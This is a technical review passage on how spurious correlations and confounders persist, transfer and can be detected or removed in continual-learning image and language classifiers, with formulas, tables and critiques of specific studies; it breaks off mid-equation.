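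Lee and colleagues compared plain fine-tuning with replay, EWC and several other methods. One of these, LWF ("learning without forgetting"), keeps the network's outputs for old tasks close to what they were. Another, PackNet, reserves some of the weights for each task. They ran each method at many settings, from strongly protecting old tasks (stability) to learning new ones freely (plasticity). For replay, the buffer ranged from 0.1% of the old data to all of it. They scored each setting by how much the model forgot minus how far it fell short of plain fine-tuning on new tasks. They then rescaled the scores separately for each method, so equal scores for two methods don't imply equal forgetting.

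### Stability carries bias forward, plasticity carries it back

With plain fine-tuning on Split CIFAR-100S, the first task's bias had little effect on the second. The share of answers that changed was 11.5% after a heavily biased first task and 10.7% after an unbiased one. Each figure is an average of four runs, so a gap this small is weak evidence by itself. But the gap was larger for all the methods that prevent forgetting, and it mostly grew as those methods became more stable. Accuracy on the second task was about the same after either first task, so the extra bias did not come from worse learning overall.

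The second task had new classes, so the model could not reuse a rule such as "greyscale means apple", but it apparently kept features that respond strongly to colour. Lee and colleagues checked this by comparing the network's internal representations of colour and greyscale images from the second task. These representations were less alike with a stronger bias in the first task and with a stronger EWC penalty.

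Backward transfer showed the opposite pattern. When only the second task was biased, plain fine-tuning produced the most bias on the first task, and more stable methods produced less. PackNet prevents this effect because later training does not change the model's predictions for earlier tasks. In Split ImageNet-100C, the fine-tuned network forgot the first task so completely that it assigned every image from that task to a class from the second. Its bias on the first task could not be computed because none of its answers were correct.

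The dependence can also persist through several unbiased tasks. When only the first of ten tasks was biased, models were in most cases still more biased on the tenth than models trained on an entirely unbiased sequence. In another experiment, which used LWF, the bias on an unbiased fifth task grew with the number of biased tasks before it.

Different biases can also accumulate. Lee and colleagues trained a model first on a task biased by gender, then on one biased by smiling, and finally on one with neither bias. On the final task, the model usually became more biased by both gender and smiling. With EWC and LWF, the smiling bias transferred most strongly at intermediate settings. Their explanation is that a very stable model hardly learns the second task's bias, so less of that bias transfers.

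### What fine-tuning on clean data leaves in place

Plain fine-tuning does nothing to protect the old weights, so it shows what later data can remove without interference. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, start with a linear classifier. For an example $(x_i,y_i)$, the gradient of the logistic loss is

$$\nabla\ell=\bigl(\sigma(w\cdot x_i)-y_i\bigr)\,x_i .$$

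Each update is a multiple of $x_i$. If a feature lies in a direction $v$ with $v\cdot x_i=0$ for every new example, the updates never change $w\cdot v$. Clean data that lack the feature therefore do not remove the model's dependence on it. In the linear model of the strict tasks, a second task without a confounder would raise the weight on the true feature from 0.2 to 1, but the weight on the old confounder would stay at 0.4. In the strict tasks that weight fell to zero because the old confounder kept appearing with random values.

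Salman and colleagues found a similar difference in deep networks. They put a yellow square on some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, trained a ResNet-18, and adapted it to other image collections without squares. They measured how often adding a square to a correctly classified image made the network misclassify it. This happened more often when the network had first been trained with the squares than without them. The effect was consistent when they retrained only the last layer and smaller when they retrained all layers. With full fine-tuning, most of the other architectures they tried were more robust than the ResNet-18.

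Fine-tuning on images where the square appeared equally often in every class removed the dependence if all layers could change, but did not fully remove it if only the last layer could. Surprisingly, the number of squares in the first stage did not predict how much of the bias transferred.

Naturally occurring features were harder to unlearn. In one experiment, people appeared with dogs but not with cats. The network remained sensitive to people after full fine-tuning on 485 dogs and 485 cats without any people. In another experiment, 80% of the old faces were men and 80% of the young ones were women. Salman and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on 10,000 faces where age was balanced within each gender. It still relied on gender more than a network that had started with balanced data, even when the fine-tuning data had equal numbers of men and women and all layers could change.

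### Clean accuracy can hide the old dependence

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) show that a network can learn to classify images without a cue and still follow the cue when it is present. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images, some of which had a small box whose position indicated the class, and then fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without boxes. The table gives percentages after fine-tuning. The last column is the share of answers that match the class indicated by the box when it appears on an unrelated image.

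| Images with a box in the first stage | Learning rate in the second | Accuracy without a box | Accuracy with a random box | Answers that follow the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | small | 75.8 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| 60% | medium | 75.7 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| 90% | small | 64.7 | 15.3 | 90.7 |
| 90% | medium | 67.2 | 49.6 | 46.6 |

The networks in the first two rows are equally accurate on clean images, and an ordinary test would not reveal a problem, but a misplaced box usually causes them to make a wrong prediction.

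With the medium learning rate, the dependence was weaker when more of the first-stage images had boxes. In a related experiment where all of them did, fine-tuning removed the dependence even at a small learning rate. Lubana and colleagues explain that a network trained this way has learned nothing about the objects, so it has to change to fit clean images, while a network that has learned both the box and the objects can fit them without changing its response to boxes. An imperfect spurious feature may be easier to avoid within a task but harder to remove afterwards.

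A large learning rate also removed the dependence, but Lubana and colleagues warn that it is likely to distort useful features. Fine-tuning would then need about as much data as training from scratch.

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more optimistic. They first trained a network to classify faces by gender, then fine-tuned all its layers to recognise other attributes, using 1,024 images for each. For seven of eleven attributes, it ended up no more biased than networks whose initial training was less tied to gender. For the other four, more data removed the difference, at around 512 images for earrings and 4,096 for bags under the eyes. The networks were then equally biased, but not necessarily unbiased, because the fine-tuning data had their own gender correlation.

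Changing the fine-tuning data helped more. Initially, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes in both the fine-tuning and the test data. With one widely used pre-trained network, the false positive rate was 46 percentage points higher for men than for women. Raising the share of women to 30% in the fine-tuning data alone reduced this difference to 27 points with no loss of performance. Raising the share to 40% reduced the difference to 5 points with a small loss of performance.

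Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze layers. That can't be the whole explanation, since the gender bias also survived when Salman and colleagues fine-tuned the full network. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference either, because 10,000 faces is more than Wang and Russakovsky needed for the slowest attribute they tracked. A more likely reason is that Salman and colleagues kept the task the same. Their network could already judge age fairly well when the second stage began, so it had less to relearn.

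### Does preventing forgetting preserve the shortcut?

*Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning* argues that replay, like EWC in Lesort's argument, can entrench shortcuts. The argument needs four premises:

1. The model learns to rely on a spurious feature in an early task.
2. The method that protects its accuracy on that task also protects this reliance.
3. The reliance affects its answers on later tasks.
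4. Later training would have weakened the reliance if the method had not protected it.

The linear model shows how all four can hold. After the first strict task, it has a weight of $a=0.2$ on the true feature and $b=0.4$ on the confounder. Let the confounder take the values $+2$ and $-2$ at random in the second task, with no new confounder in its place. Add a penalty of strength $\mu$ on changes to the weights, with each weight's stiffness proportional to the mean square of its input. Training minimises

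$$(a-1)^2+4b^2+\mu\bigl[(a-0.2)^2+4(b-0.4)^2\bigr],$$

which gives

$$a=\frac{1+0.2\mu}{1+\mu},\qquad b=\frac{0.4\mu}{1+\mu}.$$

Without a penalty, the model learns the true rule. If $\mu$ exceeds $5/3$, the confounder outweighs the true feature, and accuracy on the second task falls to 50%. The penalty doesn't help with the first task either. Because $a+2b=1$ at every value of $\mu$, the model's output on that task always equals the correct label, so it forgets nothing with or without the penalty.

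The premises hold only some of the time in real networks. EWC preserved little on ConCon, so it could not preserve the shortcuts either. In the experiments of Salman and colleagues and of Lubana and colleagues, the dependence often survived without any protection against forgetting, so protection cannot explain those cases. The best evidence for the argument comes from Lee and colleagues, who found more forward transfer with protection than with plain fine-tuning, and still more as the protection grew stronger.

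Retention can also help. If the clean task comes first, the stability that would otherwise preserve a shortcut limits backward transfer. Lee and colleagues also tested sequences where every task had its own random level of colour bias. Averaged over ten tasks, switching the colour changed 52.9% of the correct answers after plain fine-tuning, compared with 28.3% with LWF and 25.6% with replay of 2,000 images. The fine-tuned network had forgotten most of the old classes, which probably explains part of the difference. Its accuracy was 20.5%, against about 68% for the other two, and its few remaining correct answers may have been easy to change.

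The third comparison used eight blond-hair recognition tasks without any artificial skew. The average accuracy gap between men and women was 27.0 percentage points with fine-tuning, 27.3 with replay, 28.4 with EWC and 29.4 with LWF. These differences are about the size of the variation between runs, so the choice of method made little difference to the bias in this more natural sequence.

The experiment in *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning* does not test the argument. Its spurious feature, a magenta patch on some of the classes, appears only in the second task, so the model has no old shortcut to preserve. A network trained from scratch on that task did slightly better with the patch (62.8%) than when a black square covered it (60.8%). Networks first trained on other classes without patches did worse with the patch than with it covered, scoring 60.0% against 69.5%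 with plain fine-tuning and 60.6% against 69.1% with EWC. The first task seems to have kept these networks from using the patch as a shortcut, though the patch still lowered their scores. Since plain fine-tuning and EWC gave almost the same results, EWC's protection against forgetting does not explain the difference from the network trained from scratch.

### Replay can fail even with all the old data

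Lee and colleagues also tested replay on a local spurious feature, using faces. In the first task, 99% of the young people were women and 99% of the old people were men. In the second, the proportions were reversed. The buffer held all the images from the first task, so gender did not predict age across the two tasks combined.

When the two tasks were otherwise alike, replay worked, and the accuracy gap between men and women was about 3 points. But when everyone in the first task had a closed mouth and everyone in the second had a slightly open one, the gap was 63 points on the first task and 44 on the second. The model recognised 78 of 250 young men as young in the first task and 221 of 250 in the second. For young women, the numbers were 240 and 92.

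Lee and colleagues infer that the model used the mouth to decide which gender rule to apply. This combined rule fits 99% of the training data from both tasks, so few of the replayed images contradict it. The problem is hard to see in the reported accuracies of 95.5% and 89.0% because they appear to weight the groups by their share of the training data. If every group is weighted equally, the same predictions give 64.6% and 67.2%.

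A difference between the tasks can make a local spurious feature useful again, which limits Lesort's claim that replay solves the problem of such features. Capitani and colleagues add that a model can learn shortcuts from the replay memory itself, and that this makes forgetting worse.

### Language and vision-language models

A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that fine-tunes a language or vision-language model on a biased task and then measures the bias on a later one. The closest evidence is an older study by Lee and colleagues, who trained a model on two datasets of sentence pairs, MultiNLI and WANLI. The task in both is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" and "no" often signal a contradiction. The bias transferred in both directions, and the amount of transfer again depended on the balance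 between stability and plasticity.

Bias that remains after a language model is fine-tuned can come from the fine-tuning data rather than from the model's earlier training. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) tested this by fine-tuning RoBERTa-large, a pre-trained language model, on data reweighted to reduce biases linked to particular words. RoBERTa-large still showed strong evidence of bias on two of the datasets. Smaller networks trained from scratch on reweighted data were also biased, so something in those data must still have contributed. On a third dataset, only the networks trained from scratch showed strong evidence of bias.

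Recent studies each cover a single stage of training. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared three fine-tuning methods on mathematics, instruction-following and questions about documents, with spurious features in 10% or 90% of the data. More spurious data often, but not always, made the models worse, and no method was best in every case. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tested 194 models without further training. Users of such models are directly exposed to whatever the models learned in pre-training, since no later stage can correct it.

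*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the order of training to matter. It argues that the gradient towards a spurious factor, such as a persona shared by all the fine-tuning examples, is larger when the factor is more surprising to the model. Suppressing a harmful persona in safety training makes it more surprising, so the next stage of fine-tuning may teach it more strongly. Earlier training would then affect which spurious factors a model picks up later, as well as which ones it keeps. The paper does not test transfer to a later task.

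A language model may stop showing a spurious dependence in its output long before later training removes the dependence from its internal representations. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar delay in a network that learned all the rules of an artificial grammar and then trained on text that used only some of them. The network soon stopped using the deleted rules in the text it generated. But when it had to continue a text that contained them, it still completed most sequences correctly using the rules it had kept, so it must have recognised the old patterns. It lost that ability only much later. The experiment tested deleted grammar rules rather than shortcuts, which may not fade in the same way.

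## Detecting that a model relies on a confounder

A model that relies on a confounder is right as long as the confounder predicts the label. Test images usually come from the same source as the training images and share the confounder, so accuracy stays high. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) points out that the validation images researchers use to choose between models usually share it too, so choosing carefully does not help either.

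### Why the standard scores miss it

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, defined three scores that researchers still use. Let $R_{i,j}$ be the accuracy on the test set of task $j$ after training on task $i$, and let $\bar b_j$ be the accuracy of an untrained network on task $j$. For $T$ tasks, average accuracy, backward transfer and forward transfer are

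$$\text{ACC}=\frac1T\sum_{j=1}^{T}R_{T,j},\qquad \text{BWT}=\frac1{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\bigl(R_{T,j}-R_{j,j}\bigr),\qquad \text{FWT}=\frac1{T-1}\sum_{j=2}^{T}\bigl(R_{j-1,j}-\bar b_j\bigr).$$

Negative backward transfer is forgetting. Forward transfer measures how much earlier training helps on a task before the model has trained on that task. Each test set has the same distribution as its task's training data, so it contains the same confounder.

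Consider three tasks with two equally common classes. Each set of scores in the table could come from a model that relies on confounders or from one that doesn't:

| ACC | BWT | FWT | A model that relies on confounders | A model that does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50 | Uses one confounder that all tasks share | Learned the true rule in task 1 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | Uses any confounder seen so far (disjoint tasks) | Learned a separate sound rule for each task |
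| 67% | −50 | 0 | Uses only the latest confounder (strict tasks) | Did the same, but forgot the earlier rules |

The last two sound models are realistic for tasks such as digits with differently shuffled pixels, where solving one task does not help with the next.

Low forward transfer comes closest to a warning sign. If the tasks share the true rule but not the confounder, a model that has learned the rule scores 50 points, while one that relies on a shortcut from an earlier task scores zero. But sound models often score near zero too. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato did not expect much forward transfer when a model is given only the task's number.

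### Breaking the link in the test data

An unconfounded test set is the most direct check. The tester can remove the confounder from every image, as Lesort did with the coloured squares, or let it vary independently of the label. These two kinds of test set can give different results. A model trained on huskies in snow and other animals without snow could have learned any of four rules, and their accuracies would be:

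| Rule | No snow in any test image | Snow in half of each class |
|---|---|---|
| Husky | 100% | 100% |
| Snow | 50% | 50% |
| Husky and snow | 50% | 75% |
| Husky or snow | 100% | 75% |

A model that calls every animal in snow a husky could still do well on a test set without snow. Lubana and colleagues found similar behavior in fine-tuned networks, which did well on clean images but still based their predictions on a box when it was in the wrong place.

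*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) compares each classifier's performance on recordings with and without a sound that was correlated with the label in training. If the classifier does significantly better with the sound, the paper counts the shortcut as learned. This comparison can also miss the "or" rule if the sound accompanies only the target class, because the rule then labels every recording in both sets correctly.

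Both kinds of test set require the tester to know what the confounder is and to have correctly labelled images that break its link with the label, such as huskies on grass.

### Accuracy by class and confounder value

The test set can be unbalanced if the tester records the confounder's value for each image and computes accuracy separately for each combination of class and value. Delzer and Bender report the mean over these groups (average group accuracy) and the minimum (worst group accuracy). One of their training sets, for recognising blond hair, consists of 49% blond women, 1% blond men, 25% non-blond women and 25% non-blond men. Suppose a model classifies women correctly by their hair but labels every man "not blond". On images with the same proportions, its overall accuracy would be 99%, but its average group accuracy would be 75% and its worst group accuracy 0%.

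The rare groups also need enough images for a reliable estimate. The validation sets in that study had 200 images, with two in each rare group. A model that is right half the time on such a group would get both images right in a quarter of validation sets. Delzer and Bender conclude that choosing models or settings this way is unreliable with so few images. Their test set for blond hair contained 165 blond men, which keeps the standard error of the accuracy on that group to at most 4 percentage points.

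If the confounder predicts the label perfectly, the rare groups are empty, and the tester has to find or make the missing images.

Checking one confounder at a time can also mislead. For example, the rule "positive if the scene contains a blue, metal or large object" can be tested on random ConCon scenes, grouped by whether they contain a blue object. The rule misclassifies all negative scenes with a blue object and more than 99% of those without one, because nearly all of the latter contain a metal or large object. Accuracy is almost the same with and without blue, although blue is part of the rule. The dependence on blue would show up only in scenes without metal or large objects.

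### Changing the suspected feature

A tester can edit existing images instead of finding new ones. The tester changes only the suspected feature and counts how many of the model's answers change. Lee and colleagues did this in their work on bias transfer by switching images between colour and greyscale.

Their measure counts every correct answer that becomes wrong, whatever the new answer is. Lee, Jung and Moon (2023) used watermarks as the spurious feature in an earlier version of that work, *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*. They chose watermarks because networks trained on ImageNet tend to label watermarked images as cartons. They expected a second task with cartons to make a network more sensitive to watermarks on images from the first task, but the measure was nearly the same with and without cartons. They explain this result by suggesting that networks generally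 favour the newest classes, so a watermarked image could be mistaken for any of them.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, count only the changes that point to the shortcut. If feature $c$ marks class $j$ in the training data, their spurious score for a model $f$ is

$$P\bigl(f(x\text{ with }c\text{ added})=j \;\big|\; f(x)\neq j\bigr),$$

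computed on images $x$ that lack the feature. They treat a model as relying on the feature if the score is above 0.85, and as normal if it is below 0.1 for every class and every feature they tested.

For these tests, the tester must know which feature to check and be able to change it without changing anything else. Changing only that feature is easy with a watermark but hard with a person's gender.

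### The Einstellung Rigidity Index

In *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning*, Gu and Shi (2025) compare a continual learner with a fresh network trained only on the new task, because a change in the learner's answers does not show whether its earlier training caused it. Their Einstellung Rigidity Index is named after the Einstellung effect in psychology, in which a familiar method keeps people from finding a better one.

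The index has three parts, all computed on the classes that carry the suspected feature (here a coloured patch). Let $E_{CL}(\tau)$ and $E_S(\tau)$ be the numbers of epochs that the continual learner and the fresh network need to reach accuracy $\tau$ on images with the patch. Replayed images don't count towards these epochs. The adaptation delay is

$$\text{AD}=E_{CL}(\tau)-E_S(\tau).$$

With $A^*$ for the final accuracy on images with the patch, the performance deficit is

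$$\text{PD}=A^*_S-A^*_{CL}.$$

The third part uses a second version of the same test images in which something covers the patch. For each network $M$,

$$\Delta_M=\text{accuracy with the patch}-\text{accuracy with the patch covered},\qquad \text{SFR}_{\text{rel}}=\Delta_{CL}-\Delta_S .$$

SFR stands for "suboptimal feature reliance". When the patch helps the fresh network, a positive SFR means the continual learner depends on the patch more than the fresh network does.

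In this made-up example, the continual learner seems to have profited from its earlier training:

| | Fresh network | Continual learner |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs to reach 60% | 12 | 5 |
| Final accuracy with the patch | 80% | 86% |
| Final accuracy with the patch covered | 74% | 66% |

The delay is $5-12=-7$ epochs and the deficit is $80-86=-6$ points, so the continual learner was faster and ended up more accurate. But covering the patch lowers its accuracy by 20 points and the fresh network's by only 6, a relative reliance of 14 points. These results match the index's warning pattern of a clearly negative delay, a deficit of zero or less, and positive relative reliance. If the continual learner had scored 83% with the patch covered, its relative reliance would be −3 points, and its faster learning would seem to come from useful knowledge.

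### The magenta patch experiment

Gu and Shi tried the index on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 superclasses. They first trained a ResNet-18 on eight superclasses without a patch, then on four new ones. In two of the new superclasses, every image had a 4 × 4-pixel magenta patch in the top left corner. For the covered version of the test, they painted those pixels black.

Both superclasses have the same patch, so a network that used only the patch could distinguish them from the other two but not from each other. The patch is therefore a spurious feature, but not a confounder in the sense used here.

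They compared plain fine-tuning, EWC, a variant of DER called DER++, gradient projection memory (GPM), which restricts the directions in which weights can change, and generative replay. The table gives averages over four runs, with accuracies in per cent and the two parts of the index in percentage points:

| Training | With patch | Patch covered | PD | SFR$_\text{rel}$ | Classes without a patch |
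|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh network | 62.8 | 60.8 | – | – | 70.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 60.0 | 69.5 | 2.8 | −11.5 | 79.3 |
| EWC | 60.6 | 69.1 | 2.2 | −10.5 | 80.4 |
| DER++ | 60.1 | 67.6 | 2.7 | −9.5 | 79.6 |
| GPM | 60.2 | 69.4 | 2.6 | −11.2 | 79.2 |
| Generative replay | 38.1 | 50.2 | 24.7 | −14.1 | 73.0 |

The warning pattern did not appear. The patch hurt the continual learners instead of serving as a shortcut, so their relative reliance was negative. On images with the patch, four of the five learners were slightly less accurate than the fresh network, and the fifth, generative replay, was far less accurate.

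Earlier training generally helped. Fine-tuning beat the fresh network by 8.7 points both on the classes without a patch and on the images with the patch covered, but the advantage disappeared when the patch was visible. Gu and Shi suggest that earlier training steered the networks towards the content of the images. That could explain why the networks did not use the patch, but not why they did worse when it was visible, even though it had been in every training image of the patched classes.

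The adaptation delay is hard to interpret. Four of the five continual learners reached the 60% threshold much faster than the fresh network, and the fifth, generative replay, never reached it. But those four finished at only 60.0% to 60.6%, so small fluctuations could change the delay a lot. They were usually faster at lower thresholds too.

The paper's results section also contradicts its table. In the table, every method except generative replay has a small positive performance deficit, which matches the abstract. But in the results section, Gu and Shi write that these methods had a negative deficit, averaging −0.11, and so outperformed the fresh network. They also write that covering the patch improved every network, while in the table it lowers the fresh network's accuracy by 2 points. They conclude that earlier training made the networks less sensitive to the patch, but the table implies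 the opposite. The table is more trustworthy because every deficit and reliance score in it follows from the accuracies.

### What a black square changes

Painting pixels black removes one feature from an image but adds another. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out parts of ImageNet photographs and found that a ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant parts were removed first, because the network was responding to the pattern of black squares.

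They removed much larger areas than the magenta patch, which covers 1.6% of the image, so the effect may be small here. But the fresh network also lost only 2 points. With four runs and the reported spread, the standard error of that loss is about 1.7 points if the two accuracies vary independently. The loss could come from the black square or from chance, so it is weak evidence that the fresh network used the patch. This affects how to interpret the index, because a positive relative reliance means more dependence on the patch only if the patch helps the fresh network.

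Because the patch was artificial, the original photographs without it could have served as a third test condition. Photographs with natural features usually have no such original. Jain and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by retraining the ResNet on images with random parts blacked out, but the tester then examines a different network from the one in use. Vision transformers offer a cleaner solution. They process an image as a set of separate patches, so the tester can leave out the patches that contain the feature instead of blacking them out.

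### A shortcut in the order of the labels

In online continual learning, the data arrive as a stream and researchers often score the model on each new example just before it trains on it. With $f_t$ for the model after $t$ examples, online accuracy is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1\bigl[f_t(x_{t+1})=y_{t+1}\bigr].$$

A model can score well on examples it has never seen without using what the images show. Successive examples in a stream often have the same label, for instance when someone uploads several photographs of one landmark, so the model can predict the next label from the previous one.

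In *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) measured how much accuracy this can give. They used a "blind" classifier that ignores the images and predicts the most common of the last few labels. On CGLM, a stream of photographs of 10,788 landmarks, repeating the last label gave an online accuracy of 50%, compared with 0.01% for random guessing. On CLOC, a stream of 39 million photographs where the task is to predict where each was taken, predicting the most common of the last ten labels gave 17%.

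A neural network can exploit the same correlation without receiving the previous label as an input. Training on the latest examples raises the scores of their classes, which makes the network more likely to predict those classes for the next example. Hammoud and colleagues built a method that does this deliberately, by training only the last layer of a pre-trained network on only the most recent data. On the landmarks, it reached an online accuracy of 82%, well above the existing methods they tested, but at the end of the stream its accuracy on test images from the whole period was 5%. Training all layers on random samples of all past data instead gave an online accuracy of 34% and an accuracy of 42% over the whole period.

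To fix this, they propose near-future accuracy, which skips $S$ examples and scores the model on $x_{t+1+S}$, where $S$ is the smallest gap at which the blind classifier does no better than guessing. This gap was 256 examples for the landmarks and 16,384 for CLOC. For the landmarks, near-future accuracy was about 70 points below online accuracy when training used only recent data, but close to it when training used random past samples. Switching to near-future accuracy reversed the ranking of the methods.

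This test uses only the labels and their order, so the tester does not have to suspect a particular image feature. For the same reason, it misses confounders in the images. If cars stay red for longer than the gap, a model that relies on colour will still do well.

Researchers still report online accuracy, sometimes alongside other scores. *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (2026) also measures accuracy at regular intervals on all classes seen so far. DER++ scored 1.7 points higher than the paper's own system on that measure, but slightly lower on online accuracy (97.0% against 97.7%).

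### When nobody knows the confounder

A tester who doesn't suspect a particular confounder can still compare the continual learner with a network trained from scratch on all the tasks jointly. On the strict ConCon tasks, this comparison would have raised suspicion even without unconfounded images, because cumulative training scored well below joint training on the confounded tasks. On the disjoint tasks, it would have revealed nothing. The comparison can only detect the effects of training order, and it requires the old data.

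Another approach is to search the training data for features that correlate with the label. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, searches for any feature $a$ that changes the probability of a label, $P(y\mid a)\neq P(y)$. It then tests which of these features the model relies on, because a model may ignore many of the correlations in its data. The features that make up the true rule also correlate with the label, so someone who understands the task has to decide which correlations are spurious.

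Another way to detect a confounder is to examine the model with an explanation map. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score $f(x)$ back through the layers and divides it among the pixels, so that their shares add up to the score, $f(x)=\sum_i R(x_i)$. A heatmap of these shares can show that a network recognises smiling faces by a watermark in the corner. Heatmaps are less useful when the confounder and the true feature occupy the same pixels. For example, a heatmap that highlights a red car does not show whether the network used its colour or its shape.

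Checking a few heatmaps is also not enough to detect a confounder, because images without it may produce reasonable heatmaps. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) groups the heatmaps of a whole dataset by similarity. Delzer and Bender illustrate this with handwritten zeros, half of them red, whose heatmaps form one cluster for colour and another for shape. SpRAy can also use relevance scores from deeper layers, which may separate features that overlap in the image. But in their main experiments, it struggled with complex features such as gender and with very small groups.

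Adebayo and colleagues tested explanations on models they knew relied on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Heatmaps could confirm that a model used the feature when the testers knew what it was and it was clearly visible. A tester who does not know the feature may have only images without it, and the explanations did not reliably distinguish these models from normal ones on such images. Heatmaps also highlighted the feature in models that did not rely on it.

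They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Without a warning about possible spurious features, none of the explanation methods helped participants spot a model that relied on one. With a warning, only one method helped, and only for visible features. That method measures a model's sensitivity to a concept chosen in advance.

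*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may reveal spurious features the tester doesn't already know about. It evaluates these methods by comparing explanations from models with and without the spurious dependence, but outside an experiment, a tester rarely has a model known to be free of that dependence. More recently, *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* looks for concepts that recur across many explanations. If a classifier has learned a shortcut, the search counts as successful only when it finds a concept that matches the misleading sound, and checking this requires an experiment in which the shortcut is already known.

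An explanation can at least suggest what to cover in a masking test. Gu and Shi suggest covering the 2–5% of pixels that matter most to the network's answers and measuring the drop in accuracy. They recommend repeating the test with masks of the same size in random places, with masks of other colours, and on classes that are not under suspicion. These controls help separate the effect of the mask itself from the effect of what it hides. They do not show whether the hidden pixels belonged to a confounder, since covering the wheels of a car would lower accuracy too.

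## Removing a confounder that has been recorded

Hospitals usually record the scanner, the site and the patient's age with each image, so in medicine the likely confounders are often known in advance. Whoever trains the model can then choose training examples in which the confounder no longer predicts the label, or subtract the confounder's effect from the features that the network computes.

### Balancing the buffer

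Lee and colleagues, who measured how bias transfers between tasks, also proposed group-class balanced greedy sampling (BGS). It sorts training images into cells, one for each combination of task, class and confounder value, and gives each cell an equal share of the replay buffer. The first of their eight blond-hair tasks has four cells (blond men, non-blond men, blond women and non-blond women), so a buffer of 160 images has room for 40 from each. As later tasks arrive, each new image replaces one from the fullest cell, and after eight tasks the buffer holds five images from each of 32 cells.

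Meanwhile, the network trains on the biased tasks with any continual-learning method. BGS then retrains only the last layer on the balanced buffer. This can work if the network has learned useful features but its last layer gives too much weight to spurious ones.

The table shows some of the results, averaged over all tasks and four runs. As before, bias is the share of correct answers that change when the spurious feature changes or, for faces, the accuracy gap between men and women. iCaRL is a replay method that assigns an image to the class whose stored examples have average features closest to the image's own.

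| Sequence | Method (buffer size) | Accuracy | Accuracy with BGS | Bias | Bias with BGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-100S | LWF (2,000 for BGS) | 67.8 | 70.8 | 28.3 | 18.0 |
| Split CIFAR-100S | Replay (2,000) | 67.9 | 66.3 | 25.6 | 18.1 |
| CelebA8 | EWC (320 for BGS) | 95.0 | 89.7 | 28.4 | 16.7 |
| CelebA8 | Replay (320) | 94.9 | 94.7 | 27.3 | 24.8 |
| Split ImageNet-100C | Replay (2,000) | 31.9 | 33.4 | 28.9 | 21.8 |
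| Split ImageNet-100C | iCaRL (2,000) | 36.8 | 41.8 | 34.6 | 12.9 |

The comparisons with replay and iCaRL are the fairest, because BGS replaces each method's own buffer with one of the same size. LWF and EWC store no images on their own, so some of their improvement may come just from having old images. Retraining the last layer on an unbalanced buffer would be a useful control, but Lee and colleagues do not report it.

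BGS reduced the bias in nearly every comparison, but much of it remained, especially for faces. One exception is DER on the face tasks with 320 images, where the gap rose from 26.3 to 28.2 points, a change within the variation between runs. Some other entries look like copying errors. For fine-tuning with BGS, the paper gives the accuracy as 30.2% in one table and 40.2% in another, and two rows in the appendix have identical figures for accuracy and bias.

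The main alternative Lee and colleagues tested was group DRO, which gives more weight during training to the groups with the highest loss. On the face tasks, LWF with group DRO left a gap of 23.7 points, compared with 23.1 for LWF with BGS and 320 images. That difference is too small to favour either method. BGS did clearly better on the coloured and greyscale images, and it has no settings of its own to tune.

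Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the features below the last layer may remain biased. This concern is consistent with their result for iCaRL, the only method for which they retrained all the layers on the balanced buffer. It had the largest drop in bias in the table, though it also classifies images differently from the other methods.

### When a combination is missing

Balancing depends on exceptions to the correlation, such as blond men, and a fully confounded task has none. In the first ConCon task, where blue is the confounder, two of the four combinations of label and confounder have no images. A buffer with equal numbers of images from the other two is as confounded as the task, however large the buffer is. Giving more weight to rare combinations does not help either, because the missing combinations have no images to weight.

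In a strict sequence, other tasks contain the missing combinations. A balanced buffer could use them if it recorded all the confounders in every task, but retraining the last layer could still use only the features the network had already learned. In a disjoint sequence, no task contains the missing combinations. In Busch and colleagues' experiments, BGS stayed close to chance on unconfounded scenes after either kind of sequence.

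Empty cells also become more common when there are several confounders or one is continuous. With five hospitals, three scanners and six age bands, each class has 90 combinations, and many may have no patients. Lee and colleagues name both cases as open problems for BGS.

### Subtracting the confounder from the features

Regression doesn't need data in every cell because it assumes that the confounder has the same kind of effect everywhere. Statisticians have long used it to adjust measurements for age or site before analysing them. *Metadata Normalization* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) turned this adjustment into a network layer that operates on learned features instead of pixels.

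For image $i$, let $z_i$ be the value of one feature, $x_i$ the confounder and $y_i$ the label. Leaving out the constant term, the layer fits

$$z_i=\beta_x x_i+\beta_y y_i+r_i$$

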